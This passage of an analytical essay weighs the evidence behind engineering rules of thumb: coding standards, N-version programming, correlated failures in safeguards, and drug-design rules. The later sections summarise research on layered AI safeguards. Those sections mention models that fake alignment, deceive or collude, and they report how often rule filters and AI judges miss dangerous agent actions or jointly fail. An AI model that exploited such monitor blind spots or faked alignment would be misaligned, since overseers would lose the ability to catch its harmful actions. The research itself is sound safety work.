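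However, the record combines many programs on many types of aircraft, and it didn't exist when the first of them entered service. It also includes no similar jets whose software was developed under a different process, so nobody can tell how much DO-178 contributed and how much was due to backup equipment, pilots or the skill of the programmers.

Other accidents show what the standard may not cover. Daniels and Tudor describe several in which the software did exactly what its requirements specified. An Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, partly because the software delayed two braking devices until both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software followed its requirements and pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. As with formal proof, matching a program to its specification doesn't help if the specification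 is bad. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) proposed that developers instead make precise claims about a particular system and support them with evidence.

### Avoiding goto

A single rule is easier to judge than a standard, which bundles many practices. One of the best-known rules is to avoid "goto", a statement that makes a program jump to another labelled place in its text. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against it in a letter published in 1968 because he wanted people to be able to work out what must be true at each point in a running program. In a program made of loops and procedures (named blocks of code that other code can call), a reader can describe how far the program has got by listing the calls in progress, the current line and the number of times each loop has repeated. A useful description of this kind is very hard to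 find if the program can jump anywhere.

The rule against goto statements came with an argument that programmers could examine, unlike the round-number rules for sizing tanks. Many learned the rule without the argument, and Dijkstra later complained that people were making a religion out of it.

*An Empirical Study of Goto in C Code from GitHub Repositories*, published in 2015 by Nagappan, Robbes and colleagues, examined how programmers use the statement. The researchers collected 2.15 million C files from 11,627 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. About 11% of the files contained a goto. The researchers read a sample of 384 of these and found that about 80% used it to handle errors and about 40% to clean up at the end of a procedure, with some doing both. C lacks the built-in error handling of some later languages, so a jump to a common exit can be a tidy solution.

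The team then looked at repairs made after release in six projects. In four of them, no repair removed or changed a goto, and in the other two only about a dozen did. The team concluded that goto does not appear to be harmful in practice.

This is good evidence against a total ban, but it has little bearing on Dijkstra's argument against unrestrained jumping. Nagappan and colleagues acknowledge that programmers may use goto in orderly ways because of Dijkstra's advice. To test this, researchers would need to compare them with programmers who had never heard it. Repairs after release are also a narrow measure of harm, since they leave out the faults that programmers caught earlier and the time they spent trying to understand tangled code.

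### MISRA C and the risk of every edit

C has many features that can surprise a programmer. For example, the statement a[i] = ++i both increases i and uses it to choose a position in a list, and the definition of the language doesn't settle which happens first. In 1998 a group of companies in the car industry published MISRA C, a set of 127 rules for avoiding such features. A revision in 2004 had 141. Hatton (2005), in *Language subsetting in an industrial context*, sorts rules of this kind into three categories:

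- **Category A** rules concern style and have no known relationship with failure. An example is that the name of every local variable should begin with "L_".
- **Category B.1** rules could plausibly prevent failures, but nobody has measured whether they do. Hatton puts the ban on goto here.
- **Category B.2** rules have measurements that link breaking them to actual failures. One such rule is never to use a variable before giving it a value.

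Les Hatton, a software researcher, argues that a standard should ideally contain only B.2 rules, because enforcing the others can do harm. Every time programmers edit code, they may introduce a new fault. In 1984 E. N. Adams had put the chance at about 15% for corrections to some large systems. Suppose that a checking tool flags f real faults and g harmless passages in every 1,000 lines, and that programmers have to change all of them. If each edit has a probability p of adding a fault, they remove f faults and add p(f + g). The code gets worse if

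p(f + g) > f

Hatton estimates that f is about 8 in typical commercial software. The 1998 rules produced at best one real fault for every 50 false alarms, so g is about 400. If p is 0.15, programmers would make 408 edits, which would remove 8 faults and add about 61. For the 2004 rules, the ratio was about 1 to 35, which gives 288 edits and about 43 new faults. Hatton measured false alarms on seven commercial packages with 135,000 lines in total, including an engine management system and the control system of a racing car.

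The algebra is right, but 15% is probably too high for most of these edits. Adams studied repairs to real faults in large systems, while a MISRA edit may only add a pair of braces or a suffix to a number. Under the 1998 rules, programmers would add as many faults as they remove when p is 8/408, or about 2%. If p were 1%, they would add about four and remove eight. The calculation also applies only to changing existing code, since someone who follows the rules from the start has nothing to correct.

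A rule can also prevent a serious fault even if most of its warnings are false alarms. The rule requiring braces around the code that an "if" statement controls is one of the noisiest in both versions, by Hatton's measure. In 2014 Apple repaired a security flaw in iOS 7 that arose because someone had accidentally repeated a goto line below an "if" without braces. The extra line made the program skip a security check every time. Braces would probably have made it harmless.

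Larry Wagoner accepted part of Hatton's argument in *Proposal to the ISO/IEC Project 22.24772* (2007), which offered ideas for an international guide to safer programming. He wrote that guidance without empirical support distracts developers and can make software less reliable, but he still considered MISRA C a good basis for the guide.

### Comparing violations with real faults

Cathal Boogerd and Leon Moonen tested the MISRA rules on two projects at the chip maker NXP. The programmers had not been using a coding standard, so the code still contained many violations. In *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (2008), they began with about 91,000 lines of C for a small device that receives television on a phone. They ran a checker on 214 successive versions and followed each violation from one version to the next. A violation counted as a hit if programmers later changed or deleted the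 line while fixing a fault. About 17% of all lines were part of some fix, so lines picked at random would be hits about 17% of the time.

Boogerd and Moonen repeated the exercise on a larger and more mature television component in *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (2009).

| | Mobile TV software (2008) | TV component (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with at least one violation | 72 | 88 |
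| Rules that picked out faulty lines better than chance | 9 | 10 |
| Rules with no hits | 29 | about half |

In the second project, 30% of the lines contained a violation, and a single rule produced 83% of all violations. In the first, violations as a whole did worse than random choice at locating faults. Even the rules whose violations rose and fell with the number of known faults had a combined hit rate of only 7%. Boogerd and Moonen also compared each rule's hit rate with Adams's 15%, because an edit should be more likely to remove a fault than to add one, and by their count 61 of the 72 rules failed this test. They concluded that following the whole standard might have made the software less reliable, and in 2009 they rejected the idea that full compliance errs on the side of caution.

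Their figures for single rules are less reliable, and could make a rule look better or worse than it is. Four of the nine successful rules in 2008 had just two violations each, one of which was a hit. Two lines picked at random would include at least one hit 31% of the time (1 − 0.83²), so those four successes are very weak evidence. But 22 of the 29 rules with no hits had 15 violations or fewer, and 15 random lines would all miss about 6% of the time. That is too little data to call these rules useless. The method also misses some faults, because a programmer who fixes a bug by adding a forgotten check may leave the offending line unchanged.

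The stronger result is that a rule's success in one project generally did not carry over to the other. Rule 14.2 concerns statements that have no effect, such as the comparison "c == d" where the programmer meant the assignment "c = d". It was the best-supported rule in the first project, where 26% of its 258 violations were hits. In the second, 18 of its 770 violations were hits, even counting only the files that programmers had worked on. Boogerd and Moonen name one rule that succeeded in both projects, and their tables show a second. A coding rule may therefore hold for only one project, even within one company.

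Local experience helped to some extent. An architect on the television component had already suspected violations of the rules on converting between types of number, and three of the ten successful rules were about such conversions, but the architect considered the other seven less important. Boogerd and Moonen recommend that a long-running project start with a few rules that suit its field and add others as they are shown to predict faults.

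### Inspecting code

In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described a formal procedure for inspecting code. A few colleagues study a piece of code separately and then go through it together, looking for errors, while a trained moderator keeps order. The author corrects the errors, and the moderator checks the corrections. Most programmers now use lighter forms of code review, in which a colleague reads each change before it goes into the program.

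Unlike a coding rule, inspection produces a list of actual faults, so a team can see what its effort achieved. Reviewers also learn quickly whether a suspicion was right, and such quick feedback is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting experience. But reviewers get no feedback on the faults that everyone missed.

Stefan Wagner and colleagues compared review, testing and automatic checking tools, in a study that Boogerd and Moonen cite in their 2009 paper. The tools found only types of fault that reviewers also found, but covered those types more thoroughly. Testing mostly found different types from the tools. Daniels and Tudor report a 2018 trial at Warwick University in which the organizers planted 48 errors in requirements and designs for car software. A human reviewer found all 48. A tool based on formal methods, which check a design by mathematical proof, found all 48 and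 one more that nobody had planted, in 60 to 80% less time. Tudor's company made that tool, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones because somebody has already thought of them. The trial supports careful review as a way of finding faults, but it can't show how many remain in a real program afterwards.

### Where programmers' beliefs come from

Programmers have few doubts about code reviews or coding standards. In *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering*, Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird (2016) asked developers at Microsoft to rate their agreement with 16 claims from 1 to 5. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction* (2019) puts the number of respondents at 564. The claim that code reviews improve software quality had the highest average score, 4.48, followed by the same claim about coding standards, at 4.18. The developers also disagreed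 less about these two claims than about any of the others. They were far more divided over the claim that quality depends on the programming language, which averaged 3.17.

The developers had formed their opinions mainly from personal experience and much less from research. Devanbu and colleagues compared opinion with data in one case. Developers on two projects held different views about whether geographically distributed teams produce worse code, but both projects' records showed very little effect. Another popular belief is that a fault becomes exponentially more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a program. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction* cites a study of 171 industrial projects that found no evidence for it.

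The developers may still be right about coding standards, because "quality" includes how easily people can read and change a program, and programmers see that every day. It is much harder for them to notice whether a naming rule has changed the rate of rare failures. Their well-founded belief that standards make code more readable can easily turn into false confidence that standards also make it safer.

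### Rules that make a program easier to check

Most defences of coding standards rest on readability. Boogerd and Moonen acknowledge that a common style can make existing code easier for new developers to understand and cheaper to maintain, which was why Sun published its Java conventions. If everyone lays out code the same way, reviewers can spend their time on what the code does. Boogerd and Moonen could not have detected this benefit, because they looked for faults on particular lines in projects that had no standard. A better test would compare how many faults reviewers find per hour in code with and without a common style. Automatic enforcement may also help. Boogerd and Moonen cite an investigation in which Li and colleagues partly credited early automatic checking for a sharp decline in memory errors. By this argument, even a Category A rule can be worth following when programmers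 write new code, though following it provides no evidence that the finished program is safe.

Some design rules go further and make it possible to analyze or test part of a system. Dijkstra's rule was meant to keep programs simple enough to reason about. Littlewood and Strigini recommend avoiding unnecessary complexity and putting safety-critical functions into separate, simple subsystems. Daniels and Tudor object to the statistics, but they accept that a constant chance of failure may be a fair assumption for a simple safety interlock that keeps no record of earlier inputs.

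Designers can also rely less on the software. Under 1991 draft guidance for the British nuclear industry, engineers should never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n bound, testers can support that figure by running 30,000 realistic demands without a failure. Simulators have made tests on this scale much easier, although, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 2011, engineers then have to trust both the simulator and the method used to check the software's answers. If a plant needs more protection, separate equipment must provide it, and the benefit depends on how often that equipment fails at the same time as the software.

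## Do several independent safeguards multiply safety?

When separate equipment backs up a plant's software, engineers often multiply the two failure rates to estimate the risk that both will fail. If the software fails once in 10,000 demands and a mechanical backup once in 1,000, the two should fail together once in 10 million. This holds only if the failures are independent, meaning that the backup is no more likely to fail when the software has failed. Failures are correlated when safeguards fail on the same case more often than chance would predict, for example because a flood disables both or a faulty sensor gives both wrong readings. Some of the best evidence on correlated failures comes from software, because researchers can run many programs on the same million inputs and count how often they fail together.

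### Several teams, one specification

In N-version programming, N teams separately write the same program from one specification. A computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority's answer. Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed the method in the late 1970s. If three versions fail independently, each with probability p, at least two of them fail with probability

3p² − 2p³

Three versions that each fail once in 1,000 inputs would therefore fail as a group only about three times in a million.

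Some engineers also hoped to save work this way. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions proposals to accept less reliable versions, to skip checking test results by hand whenever two versions agreed, and to buy programs by mail from hobbyists. Airbus already had two different programs controlling the wing slats and flaps of its A310. Swedish State Railways used a pair to control signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

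### Twenty-seven versions and a million tests

John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each version read a set of radar points, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson did not let the students discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, which differed from version to version to avoid filtering out mistakes that several students had made. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program that had been through several million tests.

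Six of the versions never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, that would have happened about 127 times, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a Shape of Code blog post that reanalyzes the data. On some inputs, eight versions failed at once.

### The dispute with Avizienis's group

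Avizienis of UCLA and three former students objected that Knight and Leveson had tested casual classroom programming and that a rigorous version of the method would have removed most of the faults. In their own newer experiment, six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two programs can contain different mistakes and still fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson could find no sign that the UCLA group had tested for this statistically. The UCLA group had also used students. In Knight and Leveson's own data, a programmer with more than ten years of professional experience and a student with none made mistakes that tended to cause failures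 on the same inputs. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson and their critics also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if most versions make similar errors, because otherwise it detects the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that by this standard a program that always aborts is perfectly reliable. Which view is right depends on the application. A railway can stop its trains when two programs give different results, but an aircraft in flight may have no such safe state.

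Knight and Leveson were right that independence failed for this particular program, and they claimed no more than that. Their critics had a better case about how far careful development can reduce the problem. Bishop, in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a later flight-control experiment that used a stricter process and much more testing, and 11 of its 12 versions had no known faults at the end. If at most one version in three is faulty, the other two can outvote it. Bishop also suspects that the anti-missile program was close to a worst case. Its specification combines many conditions with "or", so a mistake about one condition affects the result only when all the others are false. Two versions with unrelated mistakes can therefore both fail on the few inputs where nothing hides the mistakes.

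### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why teams that never communicate should be expected to fail together. Let d(x) be the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on input x. Choose two programmers at random. Since they work separately, both of their versions fail on x with probability d(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the program will meet gives the probability that both fail:

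E[d²] = (E[d])² + Var(d)

Here E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. Multiplying the two average failure rates gives (E[d])², which leaves out the variance of d. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely for a real problem.

Suppose that on 1% of inputs half of all programmers go wrong, and on the rest nobody does. The average version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.25%, a hundred times as often, because if one version fails, the input must be among the hard 1%, where the other version has an even chance of failing too.

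The same model predicts when voting will help. For an input that a given share of programmers get wrong, the chance that a majority of versions fail is:

| Programmers who get the input wrong | Majority of 3 fail | Majority of 15 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% | 95% |

Voting corrects mistakes that few programmers make, but it does worse than a single version on inputs that most programmers get wrong. In the example above, where half of programmers fail on each hard input, three versions with a vote are no better than one.

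Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions produced by different methods. If methods A and B have difficulties d_A and d_B, the chance of a joint failure is

E[d_A]E[d_B] + Cov(d_A, d_B)

The covariance is positive when the methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative when they tend to fail on different ones. If each method fails on a separate 1% of inputs, the two versions never fail together, whereas independent versions sometimes would. In an experiment on nuclear reactor protection that Bishop describes, a fault in one program could only produce a wrong 1, and a fault in the corresponding part of another could only produce a wrong 0, so one of the two was always right. Builders should therefore look for safeguards that tend to fail on different cases, which using separate teams does not by itself guarantee.

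### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Writing N versions used to take roughly N times the work, but extra versions now take little work with AI coding agents. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five agent systems running 23 language models. Each combination of agent and model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Ron and colleagues ran the 48 programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests on a million random inputs.

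Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. If the other 21 had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs. They did so on 429, or 3.7 times as many. That ratio understates how alike most of the faulty programs were, because one program failed 10,469 times and accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. The Rust programs alone shared 419 failures, when independence would have produced about five.

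Most of the failures came from the same geometrical mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in more than one language. Writing the program in Rust instead of Pascal doesn't correct a wrong formula. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

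### Three ordinary versions or one good one

Les Hatton argued in 1997 that multiple versions of a program can fail together and still be worth having. He thought that, for the same money, three ordinary versions with a vote would fail less often than one excellent version. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) examined this argument using the 1986 data. The average version failed on about 698 inputs in a million, and the average group of three failed on about 37. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 19, far less than the factor of about 480 expected if the versions had failed independently.

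Hatton also expected the advantage to grow as the versions improved. To imitate better programmers, Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst versions from the 1986 data, and the factor by which voting cut failures did tend to rise, though unevenly. In data from the NASA experiment, the factor was smaller when the versions were more reliable. It was 64 under simulated conditions in which a single version failed about 6,400 times in a million, but about two when a single version failed only 38 times in a million. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that engineers can't count on a particular gain without measuring it, and very reliable programs fail too rarely for anyone to measure it well. Butler and Finelli object for the same reason to assuming independence at the reliability that aircraft require.

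The 2026 experiment also gives Hatton qualified support. Ron and colleagues tested voting in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Single programs averaged 387 failures and groups averaged 131, while 56% of single programs and 68% of groups never failed. However, more than half of the single-program average came from one program with 10,469 failures. The other 47 averaged about 173, so much of the benefit of voting came from outvoting one bad program. That program had about a 12% chance of passing 200 tests, but 1,000 tests would almost certainly have caught it. A fair test of Hatton's claim would compare the vote with a single program that received the same extra effort.

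Extra versions can also help find faults before a program enters service. Bishop reports that when researchers on the reactor project compared their versions' outputs and investigated every disagreement, they found 31 of 33 known faults. But this comparison can't reveal a mistake that all the versions share.

### When language models make the same mistakes

Developers who use several AI models to check an answer are relying on a kind of N-version programming. The models come from different companies, but they learn from overlapping text by similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard,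 with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Pairs of models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. So a developer who replaces two mediocre checkers with two excellent ones will probably see fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those that remain may be common to both.

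This measure differs from Knight and Leveson's. They counted how often programs failed on the same input, while Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Both measures matter for a vote, because a wrong answer wins only if several models choose it. Some questions have one especially tempting wrong option, which could lead models to agree even if they shared no training data. The cause of the agreement matters little to someone relying on the vote, but it affects the remedy, since a model trained on different data may choose the same option.

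*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Weak models may explain part of that gap. But 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time, with independent errors, would be right about 95% of the time by majority vote. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the majority vote was wrong even though some model had the correct answer.

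Correlated errors also distort grading. When developers use one model to judge another, the judge marks a mistake as correct if it would have made the same one. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company or model family.

### Ten layers of protection

AI companies often describe their safety work as defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate its appeal with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail together, the risk stays at 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

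Even a small departure from independence can make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose each layer has a 90% chance of failing in 1% of situations and about a 9.2% chance in the rest, so that it still fails 10% of the time overall. Any two layers will fail together in about 1.6% of cases instead of 1%, a difference that a small test could easily miss. But all ten will fail together in 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35%, of cases. Adding layers still helps, but the risk is roughly 35 million times the figure you get by multiplying the failure rates, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of situations in which each layer is likely to fail.

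Dung and Mai looked for such hard situations in alignment by considering seven alignment methods and seven conditions in which a method might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capability or a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human ratings, reinforcement learning from AI ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker model's judgments all fit easily into current training practice, and they shared five of the seven conditions. By contrast, AI debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activity, shared only one clear weakness. Both could fail if a model generalized from its alignment training in a dangerous way.

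Dung and Mai reached these results by argument, and they call the analysis exploratory. A shared condition doesn't show that two methods fail together, since both may be vulnerable to deception and yet fail on different models. Some entries in the summary table are also doubtful. Dung and Mai mention a risk that iterated amplification, in which a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, might lead the AIs to deceive people or collude, but the table marks the method as safe from both. The analysis is more useful as a list of combinations to test than as an estimate of risk.

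### Mixing different kinds of safeguard

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards on AI agents fail together. Before an agent deletes a database, for example, a set of fixed rules can check the text of the proposed command, and one or more language models can judge whether it is dangerous. Yang ran these layers on 560 actions that they should have stopped:

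| Layers | Missed by each | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The rules alone were slightly worse than the judge they replaced, but the rules and the remaining judge together let through a much smaller share of actions than the two judges had. Only seven actions got past both the rules and the judge, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 2.6%, still well below the rate for two judges. Yang could not determine how much of the judges' overlap came from actions that are hard to recognize. Estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

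These results support the advice in Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* to combine human review, fixed rules and AI judges with different training. But the advice has a limited scope, because a layer that fails on different cases from the others is still of little use if it fails on almost every case. The fixed rules missed 53% of the actions in a collection from areas they did not target.

Yang also added a set of rules that caught 19 more dangerous actions and cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. But any three of the four AI judges had already caught all 19 between them, so adding the new rules to those judges stopped no further dangerous actions. A developer who tested the rules alone would still have recorded a clear improvement in safety.

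## What have rules of thumb done in drug development?

Since 1997, drug chemists have used the Rule of Five as a filter for choosing molecules that people could take as a pill. Counting the molecules it rejects doesn't show how much it helps, because chemists know a lot about the drugs that reached the market but little about what would have become of the rejected molecules. Toxicologists use a different kind of rule, a safety margin, to set the first dose of a new drug that any person receives. They can get much clearer feedback, because a dose that is far too high may make volunteers ill within minutes, as one did in London in 2006.

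### Four limits for a pill

A drug in a pill has to dissolve in the gut and cross the gut wall before it can reach the rest of the body. Lipinski, Lombardo and colleagues (1997), in *Experimental and computational approaches to estimate solubility and permeability in drug discovery*, gave four signs that a molecule may do this poorly:

- a molecular weight above 500, on a scale where a hydrogen atom weighs about 1 and aspirin 180
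- a calculated log P above 5, where P is the substance's concentration in octanol, an oily alcohol, divided by its concentration in water when it can move freely between the two
- more than 5 hydrogen-bond donors, which are hydrogen atoms attached to oxygen or nitrogen
- more than 10 hydrogen-bond acceptors, which are mostly oxygen and nitrogen atoms

Chemists can work out all four properties from a drawing of the molecule, before anyone has made it. The name refers to the limits, which are all five or a multiple of five, according to a page from Birkbeck, University of London.

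These limits have some physical basis, unlike the volume thresholds for storage tanks. To cross the gut wall, most drugs must pass from water into the fatty membranes of cells. According to *An analysis of the physicochemical properties of oral drugs* (Pirie, Stanway-Gordon and colleagues, 2024), this is harder for large molecules because they tend to have more groups that bond to water and to be more flexible in solution. Very oily molecules have a different problem, since they dissolve poorly in the gut.

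Lipinski and colleagues based each limit on the 90th percentile of a large set of known drugs, so about one successful drug in ten exceeded it. As Pirie and colleagues point out, the rule is only that poor absorption is more likely when a molecule exceeds two or more limits. A chemist who rejects every molecule that exceeds a single limit is using a stricter rule than the original.

The rule also has no bearing on injected drugs, which are common. *Essential Medicinal Chemistry of Essential Medicines* (Serafini, Cargnin and colleagues, 2020) covers 345 organic drugs on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines, of which 217 are taken by mouth and 145 are injected, with some drugs in both groups. Even for pills, good absorption is only a proxy for a good drug, and medical proxies can mislead badly, as the CAST trial of heart-rhythm drugs showed.

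### The fall in failures

Chemists often credit the rule with a large improvement. By a widely repeated estimate, poor absorption and other problems with how the body handles a drug caused 39% of failures in clinical development in 1991, but only 8% by 2000. These are shares of all failures, so an increase in other kinds of failure would also have lowered the percentage. For every 100 failures in 1991, 61 had other causes. If that number stayed constant, failures from absorption and handling fell from 39 to about 5, a drop of 86%.

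The Rule of Five is very unlikely to have caused most of this. Drugs usually spend years in laboratory and animal tests before clinical trials, so chemists had designed most of the drugs that failed by 2000 before Lipinski published the rule in 1997. Some chemists at his company, Pfizer, may have used it earlier. During the same decade, companies also began to measure absorption and metabolism in the laboratory much earlier in development. Lipinski and colleagues covered experimental methods in the same paper as the rule. Measuring how well a molecule crosses a layer of gut cells gives direct evidence about that molecule, whereas the rule gives only a guess based on its structure.

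The rule may still have helped keep such failures rare after 2000. An industry-wide total can't separate the rule's effect from that of the measurements.

### What 371 approved drugs can show

Pirie and colleagues examined 371 oral drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2000 to 2022. They also calculated what the limits would have been if Lipinski had taken the 90th percentiles from these drugs:

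| Property | Original limit | Recalculated limit | Drugs over the original limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular weight | 500 | 589 | 27% |
| Calculated log P | 5 | 5.8 | 20% |
| Hydrogen-bond donors | 5 | 4 | 1% |
| Hydrogen-bond acceptors | 10 | 10 | 6% |

Sixty-four of the drugs, or 17%, broke two or more of the original limits. The share rose from 12% in 2000–2009 to 20% in 2010–2019. These two figures are approximate because the counts for the separate periods add up to 70 instead of 64.

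If the four properties were independent, only about 8% of the drugs would have broken two or more limits. The actual share was twice that because heavier molecules also tend to be oilier and to have more acceptors. All 64 drugs weighed more than 500 daltons. A second broken limit is often a consequence of size too, so chemists shouldn't count it as independent evidence against a molecule.

The exceptions follow a pattern, as Wimsatt would expect of a heuristic. Many successful drugs are now heavier than 500, but very few have more than five donors. Only two of the 64 did, rifamycin and omadacycline, and in both, the donors can bond within the molecule instead of to water. Macrocycles, which contain a ring of at least 12 atoms, are another group of exceptions. Nine of the ten macrocycles among the 371 drugs broke two or more limits. They weighed 795 on average, but a ring makes a large molecule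 less flexible. Pirie and colleagues conclude that a heavy molecule has a better chance if chemists limit its flexibility, its oiliness and especially its hydrogen bonding. They still advise chemists to keep molecules small where they can.

*Establishing a Pharmacoinformatics Repository of Approved Medicines* (Murray, Bennett-Lenane and colleagues, 2024) reports that filters such as the Rule of Five poorly describe the oral drugs in its database of medicines authorized in the European Union.

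Neither result shows how often the rule is right, because both groups started from drugs that had succeeded. To judge a rule, people need a comparison set, meaning the cases in which nobody followed the rule or the outcome was bad. Here, that means knowing how many molecules chemists tried on each side of the limits. The same 17% of approved drugs could support opposite conclusions:

| Share of all candidates that broke two or more limits | Success rate of those candidates, relative to the rest |
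|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 times as high |
| 17% | the same |
| 40% | about a third |
| 60% | about a seventh |

Pirie and colleagues consider it impossible to define a suitable set of "non-drugs". Nobody has made most of these molecules, and many of the others failed for reasons unrelated to absorption. The rule's popularity adds to the problem, because if chemists avoid molecules that break it, most new drugs will obey it whether or not it works, much as the physician's hunches about typhoid proved right because his unwashed hands spread the disease.

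Older drugs are free of this influence. Half of the essential medicines that Serafini and colleagues examined had FDA approval by 1981, long before anyone could have applied the rule, but these were still all successful drugs. A better approach is to compare drugs that patients absorb well with drugs that they absorb badly. Murray and colleagues trained a model to make this distinction from regulatory records. On drugs held out of training, its balanced accuracy, which weights the two groups equally, was 72.5%, against 50% for guessing. But every drug in that test had reached the market, so the worst-absorbed molecules were probably missing.

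### Averages that hide the scatter

Lipinski's success encouraged other chemists to look for similar rules in large datasets. Kenny and Montanari argued in *Inflation of correlation in the pursuit of drug-likeness* (2013) that many of these rules rested on exaggerated trends. The trends often looked stronger than they were because analysts had sorted molecules into groups and averaged each group before calculating a correlation.

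One example concerned solubility and the share of a molecule's carbon atoms that have four single bonds, a rough measure of how far from flat the molecule is. *Beware correlation inflation* (2013), a Practical Fragments blog post about Kenny and Montanari's work, reports a correlation of 0.972 in the grouped data, where 1 would mean a perfect straight line. The correlation fell to 0.247 when Kenny and Montanari used the individual molecules.

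Simple algebra shows how this can happen. Let S be the variation in solubility that follows the trend and N the variation due to everything else. For individual molecules, the correlation r satisfies

r² = S/(S + N)

Now suppose that an analyst puts molecules with similar values together and averages m of them in each group. Most of the unrelated variation cancels out, and only N/m remains:

r² = S/(S + N/m)

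A correlation of 0.247 means that N is about 15 times S. Averaging then has the following effect:

| Molecules averaged in each group | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

Groups of about 260 would be enough to produce 0.972. If the number of groups stays the same, a bigger collection increases the exaggeration because each group contains more molecules. People normally trust results more when they come from more data, so they are less likely to suspect this larger exaggeration.

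The trend in the averages may be real, but a chemist has to choose between individual molecules, and a correlation of 0.247 accounts for only about 6% of the variation among them. Following the trend could still help a company that makes thousands of molecules, if it loses little by doing so. Kenny and Montanari objected to limits stricter than the data justified, because a company that obeys them leaves good molecules for its competitors to find.

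Chemists may have personal reasons to obey such limits anyway. Practical Fragments points out that most drug projects fail, and that people who fail with conventional molecules are less likely to be blamed. The queen's advisers on the volcanic island had a similar incentive to give the safe answer. Approved drugs have since given little support to the idea that flat molecules are a handicap. Pirie and colleagues found that most approved drugs were shaped like rods or discs, and that the drugs in the second decade of their data were very slightly flatter than those in the first, even though papers had urged chemists to make less flat molecules.

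### How toxicologists set the first dose

A filter that rejects a good molecule costs a company money, but a first dose that is too high can kill someone. The usual method for healthy volunteers appears in FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials for Therapeutics* (2005). It has five steps:

1. In each animal species tested, find the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL). This is the highest dose that causes no significant increase in harmful effects compared with untreated animals.
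2. Convert each of these doses into an equivalent dose for a person.
3. Choose the species most relevant to people. If nobody knows which that is, use the one that gives the lowest human dose.
4. Divide by a safety factor, normally at least 10.
5. Compare the result with the dose that should start to have a pharmacological effect, and consider whether to go lower.

The conversion in step 2 rests on a rule of thumb of its own. Toxicologists usually assume that animals of different sizes tolerate the same dose per square metre of body surface. Surface area grows roughly as weight to the power 0.67, so the dose per kilogram falls as animals get larger:

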